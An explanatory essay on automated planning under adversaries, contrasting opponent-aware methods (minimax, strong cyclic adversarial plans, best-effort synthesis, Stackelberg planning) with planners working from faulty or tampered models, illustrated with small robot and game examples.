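# Planning Against an Opponent, and How It Differs from Planning with a Faulty Model

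## Planners, opponents and faulty models

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing a course of action before carrying it out. A planner is a program that reads a description of the world, a list of possible actions and a goal, and searches for actions that reach the goal. Planning researchers call the description a model. *On the Robustness of Domain-Independent Planning Engines* (Vallati and Chrpa, 2019) lists robot control, urban traffic management, battery management and the security testing of computer networks among the uses of automated planning.

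A plan can fail because an opponent acts against it, for example by locking a door while the robot is on its way. It can also fail because the planner's model was wrong, either because the engineer who wrote it made a mistake or because someone tampered with it. Researchers speak of adversaries and attacks in both settings, but the remedies have little in common. The planner needs a better strategy to deal with an opponent, but if its model is wrong it needs a better model, because any strategy computed from the old one will be based on the same error.

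### A robot, a ball and two rooms

The usual way of writing down a planning problem goes back to STRIPS, a problem-solving program for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, described each action by its preconditions, an add list of statements that become true, and a delete list of statements that may no longer hold. Any statement on neither list stays as it was. An earlier theorem-proving system had needed separate axioms for what an action leaves unchanged, such as the fact that objects stay put when the robot crosses the room, and this convention made them unnecessary.

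Later work simplified the scheme to sets of facts. A planning task then consists of a set of facts, a set of actions, an initial state $I$ and a goal $G$. A state is the set of facts that are true at the moment. Each action $a$ has preconditions $pre(a)$, added facts $add(a)$, deleted facts $del(a)$ and a cost. The planner may apply $a$ in state $s$ if $pre(a) \subseteq s$, and the result is the state

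$$s' = (s \setminus del(a)) \cup add(a).$$

A plan is a sequence of actions, each applicable in the state where it is taken, that leads from $I$ to a state containing every fact in $G$. Its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions.

Suppose a one-handed robot has to carry a ball from room A to room B. Six facts are enough to describe the situation: robot-in-A, robot-in-B, ball-in-A, ball-in-B, holding-ball and hand-free. The task has six actions, each with a cost of 1. Three of them matter here, and the other three are their mirror images.

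| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up in A | robot-in-A, ball-in-A, hand-free | holding-ball | ball-in-A, hand-free |
| Move from A to B | robot-in-A | robot-in-B | robot-in-A |
| Drop in B | robot-in-B, holding-ball | ball-in-B, hand-free | holding-ball |

The initial state is {robot-in-A, ball-in-A, hand-free} and the goal is {ball-in-B}. Picking up the ball gives {robot-in-A, holding-ball}, moving to B gives {robot-in-B, holding-ball}, and dropping the ball gives {robot-in-B, ball-in-B, hand-free}, which contains the goal. The plan takes three actions, and no shorter plan exists.

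This robot can only be in six states, so a person can solve the task at a glance. But the version Helmert uses for teaching in *An Introduction to PDDL* has four balls and two robot arms, and its robot can reach 256 states. In general, $n$ facts allow up to $2^n$ states, so planners need clever search and their running time matters.

### What the planner reads

Most planners take their input in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. As Helmert explains, a task comes in two files. The domain file holds the predicates (the kinds of fact that can be true or false) and the actions. The problem file holds the objects, the initial state and the goal. According to the guide *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL*, the standard itself does not demand two files, but most planners do. The split is practical: one domain file about robots and balls can serve any number of problems with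 different rooms and different balls. In a domain file the action of dropping a ball could look like this, with question marks in front of the variables:

```
(:action drop
  :parameters (?b ?r)
  :precondition (and (holding ?b) (robot-in ?r))
  :effect (and (ball-in ?b ?r) (hand-free)
               (not (holding ?b))))
```

The planner can predict the effects of an action only from its model. Nilsson and Fikes warned readers to distinguish the operator, which the program applies to a world model while it plans, from the routine, which moves the actual robot. The search does not check that the two agree.

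Suppose a locked door separates the rooms. The robot can move between them only if the door is open, but the domain file lacks that precondition. The planner then returns the same three steps as before, a checking program that uses the same file accepts them, and the robot stops at the door with the ball in its hand. Conversely, if the file requires a key that the robot does not need and cannot get, the planner reports that no plan exists, although one does.

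When programs learn models from observation, researchers have to choose between these two errors. *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (2024) aims to learn "safe" models, meaning that every plan made with the learned model also works under the real, unknown one. This caution can make the planner miss a solution that exists, although in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (2017), under some assumptions, the probability of a miss shrinks as the program observes more past executions.

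Repairing a faulty model requires evidence from outside it, such as plans that should work and plans that should fail at a known step. In *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026) asked language models to repair 12 benchmark domains with errors injected by randomly adding or removing preconditions and effects. In the best setting, the repairs passed an average of 92% of the tests based on such plans, but a correct repair must pass all of them. The older symbolic algorithm in the comparison passes every test by construction, but it scored only 0.49 out of 1 on a measure of how well its edits matched the injected errors, so a model can agree with every known plan and still be wrong elsewhere.

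### The true task and the model

Let $P$ be the true task and $Q$ the model that the planner gets. We can then distinguish the kinds of trouble as follows.

| Situation | Relation of Q to P | With the robot and the door |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly modelled opponent | Q equals P, and P contains the opponent's actions | A rival can lock the door, and the files list that action |
| Input attacker | Q differs from P by someone's design | Someone deletes the open-door precondition from the file |
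| Honest flaw | Q differs from P by accident | The engineer forgot the precondition |
| Attack on computing time | Q differs from P but has the same solutions | Someone adds a thousand irrelevant balls to the file |

A rival who locks a door changes the world, and a planner with working sensors will detect the change. An input attacker changes only the planner's record of the world, for instance by listing a locked door as open in the problem file.

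An attacker and a careless engineer can produce identical files, in which case a planner cannot tell which one it has by inspecting $Q$ alone. The difference is how the error came about. An accidental error can fall anywhere, and many accidental errors affect no plan that anyone will ever need. An attacker picks the error that does the most harm, perhaps one that appears only in a problem nobody thought to test. A low failure rate on ordinary problems is therefore decent evidence against accidental errors but rather weak evidence against tampering.

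Real cases can combine these situations. If the rival can lock the door but the files do not list that action, $P$ contains an opponent and $Q$ does not, so the planner plans as if the rival could not act. Deception makes the situations harder to separate. *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* (Kott and Ownby, 2015) discusses military planning, where a capable enemy conceals plans and stages misleading moves. Such an enemy acts in the world like any other opponent, but its actions put a false entry in the planner's model.

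The attack on computing time gives the planner a task $Q$ that is plan equivalent to the original, which Vallati and Chrpa define as meaning that every sequence of actions that solves one also solves the other. Any plan the planner returns is still correct, but it may return the plan late or run out of time. Many planners begin by writing out every concrete version of every action. With four balls, two rooms and two arms, "pick up" has 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 versions. Adding a thousand balls that lie in no room and appear in no goal raises the total to 4,016, and none of the new versions are useful. Vallati and Chrpa measured slowdowns from edits of this general kind in five planners.

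Computer security has long distinguished this kind of harm from wrong output. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine-learning systems partly by the attacker's objective, and slides from NIST distinguish "availability breakdown", which disrupts timely access to a model, from "integrity violations", which make its output incorrect. Under these definitions, deleting the open-door precondition is an integrity violation, while adding the thousand balls is an attack on availability.

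### Where Vallati and Chrpa draw the line

Vallati and Chrpa address the distinction directly in one passage of their introduction. They imagine an attacker who edits the planner's input to slow it down. They call this attacker a "narrative ploy" for exposing mistakes that engineers make anyway, and for that reason they distinguish their work from traditional adversarial planning. They also assume that the defender does not know about the attacker or her goals. Because of this assumption, they liken their setting to adversarial machine learning, and they conclude that the only defence is to make the planning programs themselves more robust.

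The comparison is a good one, probably because the two settings share a target, the material the system works from, and not because the defender is ignorant. People who work on adversarial machine learning know that attackers exist. The description of an early NeurIPS workshop, *Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments for Computer Security*, starts with adversaries who manipulate training data and vary their techniques to defeat new systems. A defender may be certain that someone has tampered with the domain file without knowing which line is false, and a planner may be unaware of a rival even though nobody has touched its files. We can classify both cases correctly by comparing $Q$ with $P$, but not by asking whether the defender knows of an enemy.

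### Planning for the worst case

Even with a correct model, the planner has to assume something about what the opponent will do. The cautious assumption is that the opponent will do whatever hurts the planner most. This assumption fits exactly in a zero-sum game, where whatever one side gains, the other loses.

The robot can use a north door or a south door, and the opponent can obstruct one of them. The northern route is short, but clearing an obstruction there takes a long time. The entries are the robot's costs, which the robot tries to minimize and the opponent tries to maximize.

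| | Opponent obstructs north | Opponent obstructs south |
|---|---|---|
| Robot goes north | 6 | 3 |
| Robot goes south | 4 | 5 |

The minimax rule is to take the choice with the smallest worst-case cost. Going north can cost up to 6 and going south up to 5, so the robot goes south. Its cost is then at most 5, however well or badly the opponent plays.

If the opponent commits first and the robot sees which door it obstructs, the robot can take the other door, with a loss of 4 going south or 3 going north. The opponent does best to obstruct north, so the robot's loss is 4, compared with 5 before. If neither side sees the other's choice, a robot that randomly goes north with probability 1/4 and south otherwise has an expected loss of 4.5 whichever door the opponent obstructs. Stochastic games extend the same reasoning to long sequences of moves with chance events in between.

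Minimax can be wasteful when the other agent is not an enemy. If a cleaner always parks a trolley at the southern door, the cautious robot uses 5 units every day on a trip that would take 3 through the other door.

### Four questions for every case

Planning problems with an adversary differ in who moves and when, what the planner knows, what its method guarantees, and what fails if the model is wrong.

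The timing of moves alone can decide the outcome. In *Acting in Dynamic Environments*, Chrpa, Rytíř and Horčík discuss a game in which two players send drones to collect resources. When both players have reached the same resource, turn-taking gives it to whoever goes first, whereas each should have an equal chance if they act at the same time. In another example, a hero enters a room with a trap, and strict turn-taking lets the trap kill him before he can disarm it.

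Chrpa and colleagues assume that both sides see the whole state and know every action and event that might occur. They assume this whether the other side is an adversary or nature. Kott and Ownby instead start with a commander who has to infer what the enemy wants from partial and possibly faked evidence.

A method can also work well without guaranteeing anything. Kott and Ownby describe CADET, a planning tool for US Army ground operations. For each friendly action, a rule may generate a likely enemy reaction, which then triggers a counteraction. The program does not search through alternative enemy moves. Nine officers graded plans without knowing which came from the program, and gave CADET's plans an average of 4.2 on a ten-point scale, against 4.4 for plans by human staff. These averages do not limit how badly a CADET plan could fail if the enemy reacted in a way the rules do not cover.

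A minimax guarantee does set such a limit, but the limit holds only in the model. Suppose the files list the cost of going south past an obstruction as 5, but the true cost is 9. The planner sends the robot south with a guaranteed maximum cost of 5. In the true task, the opponent can force a cost of 9, whereas going north would have kept the cost to at most 6.

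## A plan that works whatever the opponent does

The robot at the two doors met its opponent only once. In a longer task, both sides keep moving and the planner cannot know in advance which states it will pass through, so a fixed list of actions is of little use. The planner needs a policy, a rule that gives one or more possible actions for every state that may arise. Some papers call this a universal plan. *OBDD-Based Optimistic and Strong Cyclic Adversarial Planning* (Jensen, Veloso and Bowling, 2001) describes a planner that finds such policies against an opponent, and explains it with a game small enough to solve by hand.

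### A game with five states

The planner starts in state I and must reach the goal G. In I, only the planner's choice matters. Plus leads to F and minus leads to U. In F and U, the planner and the opponent each play plus or minus at the same time, and the planner reaches the goal if the two signs differ. The only real difference between F and U is what happens when both sides play minus.

| Planner plays | Opponent plays | From F | From U |
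|---|---|---|---|
| plus | minus | G | G |
| minus | plus | G | G |
| plus | plus | stays in F | stays in U |
| minus | minus | stays in F | D |

D is a dead end, a state from which the planner can no longer reach the goal. To avoid it, a cautious planner in U will never play minus. But an opponent who expects this can play plus at every step, and then the planner stays in U forever without reaching the goal, even though it never enters D.

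### Strong, strong cyclic and optimistic plans

Earlier planners could handle actions with several possible outcomes, but their models did not list the opponent's moves. In such a model, playing plus in U leads either to G or back to U, and playing minus leads either to G or to D. The model does not show who decides between the outcomes.

In a strong plan, every possible outcome of every action brings the planner closer to the goal. The five-state game has no strong plan, because any move in F may leave the planner in F. A strong cyclic plan may contain loops, but no outcome leads out of the states the plan covers, and the goal stays reachable from all of them. It succeeds if no loop goes on forever. In an optimistic plan, each action needs only one possible outcome closer to the goal, and the others may be dead ends. Jensen and Veloso (2000), in *OBDD-based Universal Planning for Synchronized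 Agents in Non-Deterministic Domains*, introduced optimistic planning for tasks where stricter plans may not exist.

An ordinary strong cyclic planner accepts U. It discards minus in U because minus may lead to D. It keeps plus because one outcome is the goal and the other stays within the plan. Its policy allows both signs in I and F, but only plus in U. The opponent can block that policy by playing plus.

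### Fair states and the backward search

Jensen and colleagues put the opponent's actions into the model. Their search works backwards from the goal and keeps a set $V$ of states that it has already covered. They call a state $s$ fair, with respect to $V$ and a policy $\pi$, if for every move of the opponent the policy allows some move that may lead into $V$:

$$\forall a_e \in A(s)\;\; \exists a_s \in \pi(s)\;\; \exists s' \in V:\; T(s, a_s, a_e, s').$$

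Here $A(s)$ is the set of moves open to the opponent in $s$, and $T$ is true for transitions that can happen. Because "for every" comes before "some", the policy must contain an answer to each of the opponent's moves, but it does not need a single move that works against all of them. The planner cannot see the opponent's move in time, so it may have to pick the right answer by chance.

In the five-state game the search for a strong cyclic adversarial plan goes like this:

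1. It starts with $V = \{G\}$. Both F and U are fair, so it proposes both states with both signs.
2. It removes any action that may lead outside the proposed and covered states. Minus in U may lead to D, so it goes.
3. It removes any state that is no longer fair. With only plus left in U, the planner has no answer to the opponent's plus, so U goes too.
4. It checks again. Every move in F leads to F or G, so F stays with both signs, and $V$ becomes $\{G, F\}$.
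5. It takes another step backwards. Plus leads from I into $V$, whereas minus leads to U. The search adds I with plus only, and stops because it has covered the initial state.

The resulting policy is to play plus in I and either sign in F. The optimistic adversarial version requires every state to be fair but does not prune actions that may lead out of the plan, so it keeps U with both signs.

We can compare the plans by assuming that the planner chooses with equal probability among the moves its plan allows, and that the opponent knows the planner chooses this way.

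| Plan | In I | In F | In U | Worst-case chance of reaching G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong cyclic | either | either | plus | 1/2 |
| Optimistic | either | either | either | 3/4 |
| Optimistic adversarial | either | either | either | 3/4 |
| Strong cyclic adversarial | plus | either | not in plan | 1 |

With the ordinary strong cyclic plan, half the runs enter U and never get out. With either optimistic plan, half the runs also enter U, but the opponent's best move there is minus, and the planner then wins half the time. So the ordinary strong cyclic plan does worse here, although it offers a stronger guarantee than the optimistic plans, because its caution in U makes it predictable.

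### Why the choice must be random and hidden

Suppose the planner tosses a fair coin at each step in F to choose plus or minus. It gets through when its choice differs from the opponent's, which happens with probability 1/2 whatever strategy the opponent uses. The probability that it is still in F after $n$ steps is therefore $(1/2)^n$, which is less than one in a thousand after ten steps. On average it needs two steps to get through. A biased coin would be worse. If the planner played plus 70% of the time, an opponent who always played plus would let it through only 30% of the time.

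By contrast, a planner that always plays plus never leaves F if the opponent knows it will do so. Alternating plus and minus does not help either, since the opponent can follow any fixed pattern.

Jensen and colleagues prove that random choice is enough in general. In a strong cyclic adversarial plan, let $m$ be the largest number of levels between any covered state and the goal, and let $p$ be the smallest probability of moving at least one level closer in a single step. The planner then reaches the goal within $mn$ steps with probability at least

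$$1 - (1 - p^m)^n,$$

which approaches 1 as $n$ grows. Their opponent may have complete knowledge of the domain and the plan. It may know that the planner is tossing a coin, but it must not see how the coin fell before making its own move. If it does, it copies the planner's sign and the coin is worthless.

| Timing | In F | In U |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent sees the planner's move first | never reaches G | never reaches G |
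| Both move at the same time | reaches G with probability 1 | can get as close to probability 1 as it likes, but not to 1 |
| Planner sees the opponent's move first | reaches G in one step | reaches G in one step |

Modelling simultaneous moves as turns gives the wrong answer for F, as in the drone game of Chrpa and colleagues. The answer is too pessimistic or too optimistic, depending on who moves first.

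Choosing at random with fixed probabilities is called a mixed strategy. The planner here mixes single moves, but a planner can also mix whole plans.

### What U is worth in a stochastic game

To understand the entry for U with simultaneous moves, suppose the planner plays minus with probability 1/100 at each step and plus otherwise. If the opponent always plays plus, the planner reaches the goal the first time it plays minus, after 100 steps on average. If the opponent plays minus while the planner is still in U, the planner reaches the goal at once with probability 0.99 and falls into D with probability 0.01. So the planner reaches the goal with probability at least 0.99, whatever the opponent does. Playing minus more rarely raises this probability but lengthens the wait.

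The planner's probability of winning cannot reach exactly 1. If the planner never plays minus, the opponent can play plus for ever. If the planner plays minus with some positive probability at some step, an opponent who knows the policy can play minus at that step. Jensen and colleagues' search requires certainty, so it rejects a state from which the planner could win 99 games in 100, or 999 in 1,000.

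This also explains an asymmetry in their theorems about stochastic games. A stochastic game consists of states, moves for each side, a probability for every transition and a reward for entering each state. Jensen and colleagues turn a planning task into such a game by giving every possible transition some positive probability and paying the planner 1 for entering the goal and 0 otherwise. The value of a state is then the expected reward that the planner can secure against the best opponent. They prove that

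- an optimistic adversarial plan exists if and only if the value is positive at every initial state;
- if a strong cyclic adversarial plan exists, the value is 1 at every initial state.

The second theorem has no converse, and U is a counterexample. Their definition discounts each step of delay by a factor $\gamma$ below 1 and then lets $\gamma$ approach 1. If the planner plays plus with probability $q$ in U, the value satisfies

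$$V = \max_q \min\{(1-q) + q\gamma V,\; q\},$$

where the first term is for an opponent who plays plus and the second for one who plays minus. Setting the two equal gives $V = (1 - \sqrt{1-\gamma})/\gamma$. This is about 0.91 for $\gamma = 0.99$, about 0.99 for $\gamma = 0.9999$, and 1 in the limit. So U has value 1, yet no strong cyclic adversarial plan starts there.

### Tests on a larger version

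Jensen and colleagues tested the planner on a scaled-up version of the game with two long rows of states. In the lower row, the planner advances if the signs differ and otherwise stays where it is, as in F. A third action moves it to the upper row, where it can only play plus, so an opponent who keeps playing plus can keep it stuck there for ever.

On a 500 MHz Pentium III, the program found a strong cyclic adversarial plan for the largest version, which had 65,536 states, in less than 32 seconds of processor time. It could do this because it uses binary decision diagrams, compact representations of Boolean functions, to handle whole sets of states at once. The largest plan needed only 38 nodes. Adversarial plans took about twice as long to find as ordinary strong cyclic ones.

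The ordinary plans allow the third action. For a version with $N$ states, Jensen and colleagues give $(2/3)^{N/2-1}$ as an upper bound on the worst-case probability that such a plan succeeds. With 16 states this is $(2/3)^7$, or about 0.06, and with 64 states it is 3 or 4 in a million. This bound is looser than necessary. At each state in the lower row, a planner choosing evenly among three actions is as likely to switch rows as to advance, so the base should be 1/2, which gives less than 0.01 with 16 states.

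This is one family of games, designed to show the difference between the algorithms. It is good evidence that an ordinary strong cyclic plan can fail almost surely against an opponent, but it doesn't show how often planning tasks in general contain a trap like U.

### The fairness assumption

Ordinary strong cyclic planning makes sense in the setting it was designed for. Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin (2019), in *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains*, use the example of removing a block from a table. An attempt may fail, but a robot that keeps trying can expect "only a finite amount of bad luck". This is the fairness assumption. (The word has a different sense in "fair state", which is about the planner's options.)

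*Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions* (Rodriguez, Bonet and colleagues, 2021) defines fairness to mean that if a state occurs infinitely often in an endless run, each of its possible successors under the policy must follow it infinitely often. Strong cyclic plans are exactly the policies that reach the goal on every run that meets this condition, while strong plans must reach it on every run, fair or not.

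Unlike a slippery block, an opponent tries to defeat the robot's plan. An opponent who always plays plus in U produces the endless run U, U, U, ..., which never reaches G. The fairness assumption rules this run out, so the ordinary planner ignores the run that the opponent will choose.

Aminof and colleagues distinguish two versions of the assumption that others had confused. In the first, outcomes are random, each with an unknown but positive probability. The second requires only that if an action is taken infinitely often in a state, each of its possible outcomes also occurs infinitely often there. The two are equivalent when the goal is to reach some state, but not when the goal concerns the order of events. One of their examples has three positions in a row, left, middle and right, and from the middle the next position may be either side. A run that repeats left, middle, right, middle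 forever satisfies the second version, since both exits from the middle keep occurring. But if the goal is to go left, middle, left without visiting the right in between, this run never achieves it, whereas random moves would achieve it with probability 1. An opponent who controls the order of outcomes could therefore defeat such a goal even while letting every outcome occur infinitely often.

Rodriguez and colleagues let the engineer write the fairness assumptions into the task. She can treat some actions as fair and others as adversarial, and she can make an assumption conditional. For example, she can assume that taking blocks off a pile eventually clears it if the actions that add blocks occur only finitely often. This is useful when she knows which uncertainties come from an opponent, but it does not replace an explicit list of the opponent's moves. In the five-state game, the planner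 accepts U if she marks plus and minus as fair throughout, but if she marks them as adversarial throughout, it rejects F as well, because no strong plan exists. She could mark them as fair in F and adversarial in U, but she would have to solve the problem herself to do so.

### When no plan can guarantee success

Worst-case planning often finds no plan, because infallible plans "seldom exist in practice", as Bui and Jamroga (2003) write in *Multi-Agent Planning with Planning Graph*. If success counts as 1 and everything else as 0, every plan that might fail has a worst-case value of 0, so the planner returns none of them. If the five-state game had started in U, Jensen and colleagues' strong cyclic adversarial planner would have reported failure despite the 99% policy.

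Bui and Jamroga's own remedy is to give credit for achieving part of the goal. Each fact in the goal gets a weight, and the planner maximizes the total weight it can guarantee against an opponent who tries to minimize it. A planner that cannot guarantee delivering two pieces of cargo will then guarantee delivering one, if it can.

*Best-Effort Synthesis* (Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin, 2021) proposes another answer within reactive synthesis, the automatic construction of strategies from a logical description of the goal. The goal is usually written in linear temporal logic (LTL), which can express conditions over time, for example that a grant eventually follows every request. Ordinary synthesis looks for a strategy that achieves the goal whatever the environment does, and returns no strategy if none can. Best-effort synthesis instead looks for a best-effort strategy, one that no other strategy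 strictly dominates. One strategy strictly dominates another if it succeeds against every environment that the other succeeds against, and against at least one more.

A best-effort strategy always exists. If any strategy guarantees success, the best-effort strategies are exactly those that do. Finding one is no harder in the worst case than ordinary LTL synthesis. Both problems are 2EXPTIME-complete, which means roughly that the running time can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. The algorithm solves one game in which the environment opposes the agent and another in which the environment cooperates, then combines the solutions.

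For planning tasks with a simple goal, Aminof, Nguyen and Rubin (2026), in *FONDANT*, describe a typical best-effort policy. In each state, it follows a strong policy if one exists from there. Otherwise it follows a weak policy, one that reaches the goal under at least one course of events. If there is no weak policy, it can do anything. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) notes that if the environment happens to cooperate and the goal becomes enforceable, a best-effort strategy enforces it from then on.

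I would not expect much from this against a determined opponent.

In the definitions behind *FONDANT*, the environment picks an outcome after the planner has acted, so neither F nor U has a strong policy, and a best-effort policy follows a weak policy in both. In U, plus and minus each succeed against some environment that defeats the other, so neither dominates. A best-effort policy may therefore go to U, play minus and end in the dead end. *Best-Effort Synthesis* acknowledges that such strategies cannot be ranked without information about which environments matter more. The paper presents best effort as valuable mainly where the environment is not purely adversarial, for instance where it is indifferent to the agent.

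*FONDANT* is a planner for both strong and best-effort policies. In its models, if the planner can win from a state, it can also win from any state in which the same facts and some others are true, so the program needs to store only the smallest winning sets of facts. Aminof and colleagues tested it on 222 strong-planning tasks and 47 best-effort tasks. In every domain, it solved at least as many tasks as the leading planners. It was slower than they were on small and medium-sized tasks but faster on large ones.

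Extra facts can hurt the planner when the opponent's actions have preconditions because, as Bui and Jamroga noticed, an additional fact may make a dangerous move possible. For example, a key lying on the table may let a rival lock the door.

Much of the recent work uses LTLf, a version of LTL for runs that end. *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (2023) found that an algorithm that uses the structure of a planning domain is much more effective than general best-effort synthesis. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) deals with cases where the agent has several objectives and cannot guarantee them all, a problem close to Bui and Jamroga's cargo example. Its prototype scaled well with little overhead.

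Hagemeier, De Giacomo and Vardi (2024), in *LTLf Synthesis Under Unreliable Input*, study a problem closer to planning with a faulty model. Their strategy achieves the main goal if all inputs are correct and a weaker backup goal if certain inputs are unreliable. Finding such a strategy is also 2EXPTIME-complete. The engineer has to specify in advance which inputs may be unreliable, so the method does not protect against an error in a part of the description that everyone trusts.

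### One false transition

*Emerson-Lei and Manna-Pnueli Games for LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Synthesis* (2025) contains a formula that makes the dependence on the model easy to see. In its test problem, a robot's next state depends both on its own action and on the environment's response. The specification is

$$\Phi = \Phi_{act} \wedge (\Phi_D \rightarrow \Phi_{goal}),$$

where $\Phi_{act}$ requires exactly one action per step, $\Phi_D$ describes how the domain behaves and $\Phi_{goal}$ is the goal. An implication is true whenever its first part is false. If the real domain violates $\Phi_D$, the robot can satisfy the specification without ever reaching the goal.

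Now suppose that the model of the five-state game contains one error. When both sides play minus in U, the true result is D, but in the model the planner stays in U. This makes U look like F in the model. The backward search therefore prunes no action in U and keeps it with both signs. It then adds I with both signs, since both lead to covered states. The planner returns this policy as a strong cyclic adversarial plan, with a guarantee of reaching the goal with probability 1.

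If the planner chooses evenly among the permitted moves, half of its runs go to F and succeed. The other half go to U, where an opponent who knows the true transitions plays minus. The planner then reaches G with probability 1/2 and falls into D with probability 1/2. It loses

$$\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{4}$$

of all runs, compared with none under the correct model. The policy is the same one that optimistic adversarial planning returns for the true game, except that the optimistic planner promises only a positive chance of success.

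The planner's losses depend on the opponent, who can benefit from the error without having caused it. An opponent who always plays plus never sends the planner to D, so the error goes unnoticed. An opponent who plays at random sends the planner to D in a quarter of the steps taken in U and keeps it in U in another quarter, so the planner loses a third of the runs that enter U and a sixth of all runs.

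A planner might try to learn the opponent's rules by observation. *Symbolic Planning and Control Using Game Theory and Grammatical Inference* (Fu, Tanner and colleagues, 2012) combines such learning with the computation of winning strategies. Their method is guaranteed to succeed if the true rules belong to the class that the learning algorithm can identify, the system observes a sufficiently informative sample, and the task is winnable. The second condition is awkward in the five-state game because the planner can discover the false transition only by falling into D, which loses that run.

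## Sabotage before the planner starts

In the five-state game, the opponent could respond to every step the planner took, but many saboteurs can act only before the planner starts. For example, someone blocks roads during the night, and in the morning a driver sees the barriers and plans a route around them. Speicher, Steinmetz and colleagues (2018), in *Stackelberg Planning*, turned this into a planning problem in which a leader moves first and a follower sees the result and responds. The name comes from the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who described such games in a 1934 book on markets.

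### Two players in one task

A Stackelberg planning task has facts, an initial state $I$ and a goal like any other planning task, but its actions are divided between two players. The leader owns the set $A_L$ and the follower owns the set $A_F$, with no action in both. The leader first carries out a sequence of its own actions, which takes the world from $I$ to some state $s$. The follower then plans from $s$ with its own actions. Only the follower is trying to reach the goal, and the leader tries to make it harder to reach.

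Two numbers describe every state $s$ that the leader can reach. $L^*(s)$ is the cost of the leader's cheapest way of getting there. $F^*(s)$ is the cost of the follower's cheapest plan from there, or infinity if the follower has no plan. The leader wants the first to be low and the second to be high. A state $t$ dominates $s$ if

$$L^*(t) \le L^*(s) \quad\text{and}\quad F^*(t) \ge F^*(s),$$

with at least one of the two inequalities strict. The solution of the task is the set of all states that no other state dominates. Speicher and colleagues call these states equilibria, and their cost pairs form what economists call a Pareto frontier.

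Suppose a robot can reach its destination by three separate routes, which cost 2, 4 and 9, and the leader can cut any of them at a cost of 1 each.

| Routes cut | Leader's cost | Robot's cheapest plan | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 2 | – |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | – |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | (0, 2) |
| 9 | 1 | 2 | (0, 2) |
| 2 and 4 | 2 | 9 | – |
| 2 and 9 | 2 | 4 | (1, 4) |
| 4 and 9 | 2 | 2 | (0, 2) |
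| all three | 3 | no plan | – |

The frontier is (0, 2), (1, 4), (2, 9) and (3, no plan). It also measures the robot's robustness, since a saboteur who can make only one cut cannot raise the robot's cost above 4. Speicher and colleagues also had this use in mind. They mention that a road breakdown in their city, which blocked reasonable access to the campus for three weeks, inspired their transport examples.

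Earlier work on Stackelberg games combined both sides' costs into a single utility for the leader. That requires an exchange rate, for example between the price of a software update and the value of stolen data. With the frontier, the reader makes this choice. Speicher and colleagues also assume that the leader's moves are deterministic and that the follower sees them. In security games, by contrast, a leader patrolling an airport may do better by choosing at random.

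### Searching through the leader's moves

Leader-follower search is a search within a search:

1. Put the initial state in a queue, with leader cost 0, and start an empty list of results.
2. Take a state from the queue and run an optimal planner for the follower from there.
3. If no stored result dominates the new cost pair, store it and delete any stored results that it dominates.
4. Apply every leader action that is possible in this state. Add each new state to the queue unless the search has already reached it at the same or a lower cost.
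5. Go back to step 2 until the queue is empty. The stored states are then exactly the frontier.

With $n$ routes, the leader can reach $2^n$ states, and each one requires a separate run of an optimal planner. Speicher and colleagues use three techniques to reduce this work.

Follower-search pruning skips runs of the follower's planner. If the leader cuts route 4 first, the robot's best plan still works because it uses route 2. The robot's cost in the new state is therefore at most 2, while the leader's cost has risen to 1. The pair (0, 2) dominates this state, so the search doesn't need to run the planner there.

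Leader-search pruning discards whole branches. It needs an upper bound on the damage the leader could still do, and the implementation uses one bound for all states. Once the search finds a state where the robot has no plan at a leader cost of 3, it can drop every state that costs the leader more than 3. In some tasks, the leader can never block the goal completely. For these, the program computes the bound by removing from the initial state every fact that some leader action might delete, then solving the follower's task once. If the leader could not cut route 9, this bound would be 9. The leader can reach it with two cuts, so the search could drop any state that costs the leader more than 2.

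The third technique is partial-order reduction, which avoids trying the same cuts in every possible order. The usual version starts from actions that the player needs for its goal. The leader has no goal, so Speicher and colleagues start from the follower's current best plan. As long as that plan works, the leader gains nothing from further actions, so any useful sequence must contain an action that breaks that plan. The search can try those actions first and ignore the rest for now. In the example, it cuts route 2, then 4, then 9, and visits four states instead of eight. With 20 such routes, it would visit 21 states instead of 1,048,576. The reduction is usually smaller if the leader has to travel to a road before cutting it, because the search then has to consider the leader's movements too.

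### How large the tasks can be

Speicher and colleagues tested the search on 3,263 tasks from three transport domains, the puzzle game Sokoban, and simulated attacks on computer networks. In the transport domains, the leader removed roads from the network, and in one variant it had to drive over that network to reach each road first. In Sokoban, it placed walls on the board. The number of leader actions ranged from 1 to 4,096, and each run had 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory.

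The search solved between 80% and 100% of the Sokoban tasks at every size, because a few walls are nearly always enough to end the game. In two of the transport domains, Logistics and Visitall, it solved very few tasks even when the leader had few actions, because computing the follower's optimal plans took too long. Each of the three techniques often reduced the running time by orders of magnitude, but this made little difference to the number of tasks solved, except in the network domain.

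A greedy variant replaces the follower's optimal planner with a faster one that accepts any plan. It solved about 90% of the Logistics and Visitall tasks that had few leader actions, and a smaller share as the number of leader actions grew. But the faster planner may send the follower on a detour, which makes the leader's move look more harmful than it is. On average, the area under the greedy frontier was about 10% larger than under the correct one, and in Visitall it was twice as large. When the leader is a saboteur, this error makes the road network look more fragile than it is. The error is worse when the leader is defending a computer network, because it makes the defence look stronger than it is.

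Torralba, Speicher and colleagues (2021), in *Faster Stackelberg Planning via Symbolic Search and Information Sharing*, found that the frontiers in the older benchmarks were short. The average frontier had between 1.26 and 2.32 entries, depending on the domain, and no Sokoban frontier had more than two. A frontier with one entry means that the leader has no useful move. These benchmarks are therefore a weak test of how well the method handles gradual trade-offs, and Torralba and colleagues added new ones with longer frontiers.

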